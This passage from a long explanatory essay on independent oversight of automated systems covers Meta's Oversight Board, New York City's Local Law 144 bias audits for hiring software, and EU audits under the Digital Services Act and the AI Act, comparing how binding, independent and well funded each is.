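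All three bind Meta, but only on whether the particular post stays up. The Board's recommendations about Meta's rules and software are advisory, as are its longer opinions on broad policy questions. Meta has 60 days to reply to a recommendation and may refuse it.

Even the Board's binding power rests on a promise, because it comes from a charter that Meta accepted voluntarily. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one". The Board replies in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, that Meta has kept its promise to honour rulings and answer advice. That is a real achievement, and one that Axon's board could not claim. But restoring a single post costs Meta almost nothing, so its compliance so far is weak evidence of how it would treat an expensive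 order.

### A cartoon in the matching bank

A case from Colombia shows how the two powers work together. In September 2020, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta's software removed the post in January 2022 because a reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a "bank" of images that human reviewers had judged to break its rules. The software finds and removes every copy of an image in the bank, whoever posted it.

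The user appealed to the Board, which decided later in 2022 that the cartoon broke no rule. The Board noted that 215 people had already appealed against removals of the same image and that 98% of them had won. Meta's reviewers had therefore found the same mistake about 200 times, but nobody had corrected the bank that kept causing it.

The binding part of the decision covered only the one post. The Board also advised Meta to re-examine any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals, and to delete it from the bank as soon as someone found it harmless. Meta could have declined, but the Oversight Board reports that the company set up a team to manage the banks better and built a tool to detect "spikes" of harmless posts among the software's matches. Anyone who posts a wrongly banked image now has a better chance of keeping it up, though the Board gives no figure for how many wrongful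 removals this has prevented.

In 2020 Meta's software removed an Instagram post from Brazil that used photographs to show the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's Oversight Board found that the software was missing the overlaid text that made the purpose of such images clear. Meta later added a classifier for health content. Over 28 days in 2023, more than two years after the ruling, it sent 1,000 more breast cancer posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

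### A few dozen cases a year

Critics often point to how few cases the Board can hear. According to its 2023 annual report, it received about 400,000 appeals and issued a little over 50 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. The pace seems to have stayed in that range, since a 2026 ruling on an AI-generated sexual video has the case number 2026-021. Meta makes far more decisions than the Board receives appeals. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct policy alone.

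The Board answers that one case can change the treatment of millions of posts, as the Colombian cartoon did. This is a good answer as long as Meta takes the advice, and the published figures on that need careful reading:

| Who counted | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 2024 annual report | 317 | 74% | Carried out, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
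| Board, five-year review | more than 300 | 75% | "Implemented" |
| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 326 | 80% | Commitments to carry out the advice or explore whether it is feasible |

The top row comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and the bottom one from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Board's two percentages are so close that "implemented" probably has the same broad meaning in the five-year review as in the annual report. If so, the share of advice that Meta has fully carried out and would not have acted on anyway is below 74%. None of the percentages is weighted by the importance of the recommendations.

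The Board's data team tries to measure the effects of the Board's decisions directly. In 2022 the Board told Meta to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" Iran's leader. The number of posts containing it then rose by 29% across the same Instagram pages, groups and accounts. After Meta loosened its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the number of widely viewed posts using the word rose by 19.5%. These measurements are better evidence than a count of Meta's promises, although news events could also have caused the increases. The measurements depend on data from Meta, and Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* describes the company as not always forthcoming.

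### Advice on the machinery

The critics are largely right that the Board cannot order Meta to change its software. The Board asked Meta to publish how confident a classifier must be before it removes a post without human review. This is the same kind of threshold the bank sets on its filter. Meta has explained more about how its software works, but the Board says Meta has not fully met the request.

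Some of the Board's advice on Meta's systems has worked. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta used to give posts by prominent users extra checks before removing them, and harmful posts stayed up while they waited. After the Board made 32 recommendations, Meta cut resolution time by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the review queue. But the Board relies on Meta for information and learned of cross-check because a whistleblower revealed it, which is a poor sign for its oversight.

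Meta itself initiated its largest recent policy changes. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech and said its automated systems would now search only for severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. The new system was already running by April, when the Board responded with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

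Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The Board replied that the notes are not a sufficient replacement for professional fact-checkers and that Meta should keep both. Meta may still take this advice, but it is not obliged to. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement.

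The record on AI-generated content is similarly mixed. The Board pressed Meta to label such content, and over 29 days in October 2024 Facebook users saw labels on more than 360 million items and Instagram users on 330 million. Users clicked to learn more on fewer than 2% of the Facebook items and about 4% of the Instagram ones. Labels also do little for someone whose face is in a fake. In June 2026 the Board told Meta to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). By September it was calling Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (quoted in Bell, 2026, an Engadget report on the ruling). That month it also published a decision ordering Meta to take down a fake video of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, 2026, *AI Video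 Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*).

### Money in trust

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed or punish an unwelcome ruling by cancelling this year's budget. The Board's *How We Are Governed* explains that the trust owns the company that supports the Board's work. Few overseers in this field have funding this well protected. Members also serve fixed terms, and the Board has its own leadership.

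But trustees can spend only what is in the trust, and Meta decides whether to add more. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced funding for the Board through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, put the new sum at $13 million. Meta's first two commitments, each meant to last several years, were $130 million and $150 million.

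Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might then stop paying altogether. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. Platformer's sources attribute this to shifting priorities and tight budgets while Meta spends heavily on AI, and they do not describe it as revenge for particular rulings. The trust was built to prevent such revenge, but it does not protect the Board if Meta loses interest in it.

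### Looking for work at AI companies

The Board would like to oversee AI products as well as posts. In July 2026 it published tests of ten AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and warned that they could be restricting users' free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. On October 1 the Board addressed *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) to the companies building AI, and announced research on how platforms should use language models to moderate posts. The Board accepts that Meta's move to more advanced AI moderation could reduce wrongful removals and work better in neglected languages. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, it asks for published data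 and independent oversight during the change.

Two Oversight Board members, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, argue for copying the board's model in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*. They want overseers to apply standards from outside the company and to publish their decisions, so that each decision sets a precedent and anyone can criticise it. Some AI developers have instead promised committees of their own boards of directors, which a later section covers.

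The Board can't work formally with other companies unless Meta approves changes to the Board's legal documents. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reported in April 2026 that Meta had so far declined to move forward. Meta, which may stop paying for the Board, can therefore also keep it from finding other customers, unless the two sides agree on a new body, which Platformer lists among the options.

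The Oversight Board's model might also fit AI products less well than its members hope. A removed post is a single item whose owner knows it is gone, but an AI agent makes its decisions in private, so a person it treats unfairly may never learn that there was anything to appeal.

### The two boards and the six questions

Axon's board judged ethical matters early, often before a product existed, and made some of its findings public. But Axon kept all the power to act, and when Smith was in a hurry, the company didn't even consult the board as it was supposed to. The board counts as an independent ethical layer only in the loose sense.

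Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to meeting the strict definition. It rules on ethical questions, publishes its reasons, and can compel Meta to restore or remove a post. It is only partly independent, because outsiders choose and decide the cases but Meta writes most of the rules they apply and controls changes to the Board's powers. The money Meta has already paid the Board is secure, but later funding is uncertain. The Board's greatest weakness is timing, since it acts only after the software has made a decision, usually months later. It also reviews only a tiny share of those decisions. European law now requires outside audits of large platforms like Meta's, and these audits examine whole systems instead of single posts.

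With a board on Meta's model, the bank would let the hotel appeal over its $240. The board would probably pass over the appeal, along with thousands of others. If the board did pick it, the hotel would get its money back, and the board could advise the bank to hear from merchants before crediting customers. The bank would have 60 days to respond and could reject the advice.

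## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Axon and Meta set up their boards voluntarily, but New York City requires independent review for one use of AI. *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

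The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it does not apply to the hotel. It could apply to the bank if the bank used software to score job applicants for its New York offices.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening candidates. It doesn't cover spreadsheets, junk email filters, or software that looks for potential candidates before they have applied.

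The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that these rules define substantial assistance as an employer relying on the software's result alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

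Suppose the bank gives the software's score a weight of 40%, work experience 30% and a written test 30%. The law applies because the score counts most. If the bank changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, and never uses the score to overrule the other two, the law no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. The bank assesses for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to report its conclusion to anyone.

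An employer covered by the law must have the tool audited every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. The employer must give this notice at least 10 business days before using the tool, but a general statement on its careers page is enough. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, though Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

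The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The city can also ask a court to order an employer to comply. The fines and court orders apply to employers, although most lease their tools from vendors who built the model and hold its training data.

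### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the bank's software advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Equal selection rates would give a ratio of 1. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

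Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This is only a rule of thumb, but a ratio of 0.6 would normally count as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

Under Local Law 144, the bank would have to publish the 0.6 and could then keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results. The bank would decide whether to repair the tool, replace it or leave it unchanged. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

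Federal law may now offer less backup than it did in 2021. It has long made some hiring practices illegal because of their unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it.

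Employers and auditors also have a lot of discretion over the audit. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, though it bars anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has a financial interest in either company, or helped to build or use the tool. The audit can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and can cover a limited period or region if the summary explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

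### What a good ratio can hide

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine low ratios among 386. This conflicts with the later result less than it seems to, because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 each, and a few low ratios could still affect a large share of the audits. The later sample was also much larger.

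Even a ratio close to 1 may be misleading, partly because it only compares how many men and women score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the bank interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, women's interview rate is 0.33 times men's, but the audit doesn't have to report that figure.

Audits can also hide discrimination by pooling results from different jobs and even different employers. For example, a tool might advance 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. In each job, the disadvantaged sex advances at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. But when the results are pooled, 90 of 200 applicants of each sex advance, so the ratio is 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports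 on a Stanford study in which tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

Pooling also makes it hard to tell whose conduct an audit describes. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably share some underlying results for tools from the vendor HireVue. The law permits this, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

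Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audit leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so that the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 60 applicants don't state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 of 160 and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool advanced all 60 women instead, the ratio would be 1.31.

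Some data was missing in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues tested what would happen if all the missing applicants came from one group, trying each group in turn. Under this assumption, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that vendors cite as proof of fairness.

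About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when a tool has too little historical data. In some audits, the test data included applicant scores from a random number generator. A ratio calculated from random scores does not measure how the tool treats real people. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits for their auditing firm, Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the issues that future laws should address.

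### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

To learn what a job seeker would find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed.

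Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so the true number of notices may be higher.

Existing audits can be hard to find. A month after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had located reports from 14 employers, while Fleischer-Black, using tips from lawyers and auditors, found results from five companies for *NYC AI Audit Law*, an article in Cybersecurity Law Report. Employers put the reports in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, and the city does not collect them in one place. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address.

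### The city's checks and the Comptroller's

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, city staff had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

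The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. The problems are potential violations, not proven ones, but the gap between one and 17 is too big to be explained by differences in interpretation alone. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

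All 32 companies had already published something, because the city took their names from lists of known audits. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed faults in published audits, but it doesn't cover the much larger number of employers that published nothing.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints and received very few, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software scored them, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

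The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, look for unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Without at least some of this work, it can't know whether non-compliance is widespread.

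Sam Levine, previously a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The new mayor has given the department more money and staff, so limited resources are now a weaker reason to wait for complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Still, any increase in enforcement of Local Law 144 would start from a low level. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and the Comptroller found that such actions had been rare.

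### Why so few employers publish

Some employers have stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others doing the same. This probably explains only part of the gap. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and cite an industry report that more than 98% use software to track applicants. That software often includes AI, but a company can use it to store applications without using it to rank applicants.

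Other employers decide that the law doesn't cover them. Of the 26 that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said so. A company could give that answer because it uses no hiring software, or because it gives its software's score slightly too little weight for the law to apply. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

Still others break the law. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues, whose study Wright and colleagues cite, said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then kept it private. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 level. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because publishing it gives evidence to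 anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. A lawsuit may cost far more than the fine, which employers have been unlikely to face.

The evidence shows that some employers fall into each group, but not how many. Searching websites can't provide the numbers, because all three kinds of employer look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation unless someone knows whether the employer needed one. Self-classification probably accounts for a large share of the missing audits, since changing the weight of a score is cheaper than paying for an audit or giving up the software. To find out, the city would have to randomly select employers that published nothing and examine their software and how recruiters use it. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but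 the Comptroller concluded that the city could do so.

A Connecticut law due to take effect in October 2027 borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which New York's audit law does not prohibit.

### Local Law 144 and the six questions

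The audit addresses an ethical matter, fairness in hiring, but only with respect to race and sex. It does not cover age or disability, or any harm other than unequal selection.

The city sets the calculation and an outside auditor carries it out, so the audits count as an independent ethical layer in the loose sense. But the employer decides whether the law applies. The employer or the vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

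The audit must be done before the tool's first use and again each year, so it examines groups of past decisions and can't catch an unfair rejection as it happens. Its best feature is that employers have to post it publicly, which is the only reason researchers could find the faults in these audits. Neither a filter vendor nor Axon's board had a legal duty to publish numbers that might embarrass the company.

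The law prohibits using a tool that hasn't been audited, but it doesn't prohibit using one because of its audit results. The bank would commit a violation each day it used the software without an audit. If an audit showed a ratio of 0.6, the bank could post the result and immediately go on screening applicants with the software.

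## European Union audits of platforms and high-risk AI

New York City's audit law carries small fines, and its regulator has mostly waited for complaints. Two European Union laws carry much heavier penalties. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor every year, while the AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own products.

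### How the platform audits work

The DSA's audit rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 25 of them, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and Booking.com. Auditors examine how these services handle illegal posts, complaints, advertising and children's safety. They also examine recommender systems, the AI that picks which posts or products each user sees. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess its service every year for "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights, public health or elections, and to reduce them.

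Under Article 37, the platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest and have the technical skill to audit algorithms. It can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must step down after ten consecutive years. It also can't sell the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the year before or after the audit. When the law was a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) asked for auditing and consulting to be kept separate, because a firm that wants consulting work has a reason to give good grades. The final law separates them only partly, since an auditor may still advise the platform on unrelated matters.

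The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor grades compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes for any grade other than "positive". The platform then has one month to write a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It can refuse a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it will do instead.

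According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal information service, the platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit, and the Commission can consider the results when it supervises the platform. The auditor can't impose penalties, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

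### What the auditors found

KPMG compared the 23 audit reports that platforms published in late 2025 with the first round from 2024. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the audit system works.

| Grades | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| All obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| All obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
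| Negative on telling people what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Negative on giving priority to reports from approved expert groups | 0% | 23% |
| Negative on telling users the outcome of their complaints | 15% | 24% |
| Negative on recommender systems | 13–25%, depending on the rule | 0% |

Nineteen of the 23 platforms still received a negative opinion overall, because a few failed obligations can outweigh dozens of good grades.

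The moderation failures were mostly procedural. Platforms sent decisions late or not at all, and some couldn't identify reports from the expert groups whose warnings they must handle first. These failures harm people trying to get threatening posts removed, and Meta's Oversight Board could hardly have measured them by reviewing individual posts.

Recommender systems received no negative grades in 2025, though 18–30% of their grades, depending on the rule, were only "positive with comments". This result is less impressive than it looks because auditors have tested these systems lightly. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors applied the same rules to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. One rule requires platforms to let users change the options that shape their recommendations. At YouTube, the accounting firm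 EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings and concluded that the settings had an effect, but didn't report its size. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to find. At TikTok, KPMG acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the settings had worked all year, because it lacked evidence about every change to the software. The paper found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while the other platforms got positive ones despite similar gaps in the evidence.

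The checks on children's safety had similar weaknesses. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Meta's auditor took this to mean the age users had given, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had confirmed the sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

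Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces part of the problem to the audit contracts. EY agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so it used definitions written by Meta's managers. For example, Meta defined "frequently" posting plainly illegal content as seven violations in a year, with penalties then starting at a 24-hour block. Holznagel also criticises EY for not mentioning a known complaint that Facebook users who choose a feed without profiling don't stay on it.

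The auditors also excluded much of the software. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the DSA requires "a reasonable level of assurance" that a platform has complied. But EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in theirs. The Commission's detailed rules require auditors to test algorithms only when they have "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that years of research, press coverage and leaks should have given any auditor such doubts.

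Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite a TikTok study using accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only read TikTok's description of the feature would have missed this.

Some of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 is probably real. The share of negative grades for manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%, and KPMG describes better risk procedures at most platforms. But Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, concluded from the platforms' second set of risk reports that recommender systems were still the "least assessable" part of systemic risk. Platforms can also get better grades by improving their paperwork without changing what users see. The results also reflect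 changes in auditors, as the case of X shows.

### X changes its auditor

Most auditors in the first round refused to grade any obligation that the Commission was already investigating. EY left out 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason, arguing that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, recommends this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to skip these obligations, which are often the ones where an outside view would be most useful.

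X, formerly Twitter, had been under investigation since December 2023, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, graded the disputed obligations anyway. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give a negative grade on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but never produced the document. FTI also objected that X had counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts up but limits their spread, only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to also consider the harm those posts might do.

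X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round X hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. According to KPMG, BDO gave X no negative grade on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was still negative because so many investigations were open.

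Changing auditors is legal and can help keep audits independent, which is why some EU audit rules require it. X was also right that only the Commission and the courts can settle what the law means. That justified treating FTI's advice as provisional, but not rejecting all of it. X could have written the missing data assessment without waiting for a ruling. X promised no change on systemic risk in response to the harshest audit of the first round, and FTI, which wrote the audit, lost the client, which may discourage other auditors from being as strict.

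On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for an inadequate public archive of advertisements, a misleading verification badge and other breaches of transparency rules. The Commission based the decision on its own legal findings, and the investigation into systemic risk was still open. Regulators do read the audits. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes them spending a year searching the first round for common risks, but there is little sign that FTI's negative grades had any consequences for X.

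### Who assesses a high-risk AI system

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if a company intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. If the bank operated in the EU, software that scored job or loan applicants would normally be high-risk, but the agent handling the $240 hotel charge almost certainly would not be.

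Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and security. In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality controls and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to examine the system before people start using it, but national authorities can later demand the documents and order an unsafe system off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

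The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. The body examines the provider's quality controls and documents, can run further tests, and refuses a certificate if the system doesn't meet the requirements. A provider that needs a certificate can't legally sell the system without one.

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. Providers of these systems can usually choose self-assessment instead if they have fully followed official technical standards. The Act prescribes self-assessment for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, although Standard Intelligence, a company that publishes compliance guidance, notes that providers can hire a notified body voluntarily. Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own safety laws,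 which often involves an outside assessor.

According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers know product safety, whereas software such as hiring tools poses different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

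### Later dates and few assessors

These rules do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed them. The rules for the uses in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and remain exempt as long as it did not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

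One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to measure systems against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first AI Act standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only gained time, because the amendments left excessive demands on high-risk systems largely in place.

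Assessors are scarce too. Standard Intelligence wrote in early 2026 that EU countries had designated "only a small number" of notified bodies under the Act, without giving a figure, and that several countries had not yet set up the authority that approves them. The amendments should speed up approval. An organisation can now apply once for approval under both the AI Act and product safety law. Many bodies that already certify products can also assess the AI inside them, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

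### Should companies assess themselves?

The shortage of assessors is a strong practical argument for self-assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 systems needed certificates and 20 notified bodies could each assess 50 a year. Assessing them all would take five years. Certificates for Annex III uses last at most four years, so the first systems would need new certificates before the last systems had received their first.

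Outside assessment is also harder for small companies to afford than for large ones. AI systems change often, and a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A company that has to wait months for an outside assessor might delay an update that would make its system safer. The provider also knows the system better than any outside assessor could.

The argument against self-assessment is that the provider profits if its system passes. Before that assessment, the provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. It must document and register that decision, but doesn't need anyone's approval. In New York, most employers who could decide for themselves whether the audit law applied decided that it didn't. Rejected job applicants and borrowers would also struggle to notice a false declaration, because the company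 keeps the technical file.

For now, self-assessment is probably the right choice for most of these uses. The DSA audits show that outside auditors without clear criteria tend to adopt their client's, and an assessor of hiring software would face the same difficulty today. This is a reason to finish the standards. Once they exist and more assessors are available, the case for leaving hiring and credit to self-assessment will be much weaker. In the meantime, national authorities could inspect a random sample of declarations, which would need far fewer experts than certifying every system.

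The amendments also partly address the problem of X and its auditor. The European Commission's AI Office will take charge of some required outside assessments, mainly where one company made both the general-purpose model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform. A notified body will do the assessment on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays, but the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it, so a company could not simply replace an assessor it disliked. The arrangement covers few systems because it applies only where the Act already requires an outside assessment, and it excludes regulated products.

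### Outside evaluators for the most advanced models

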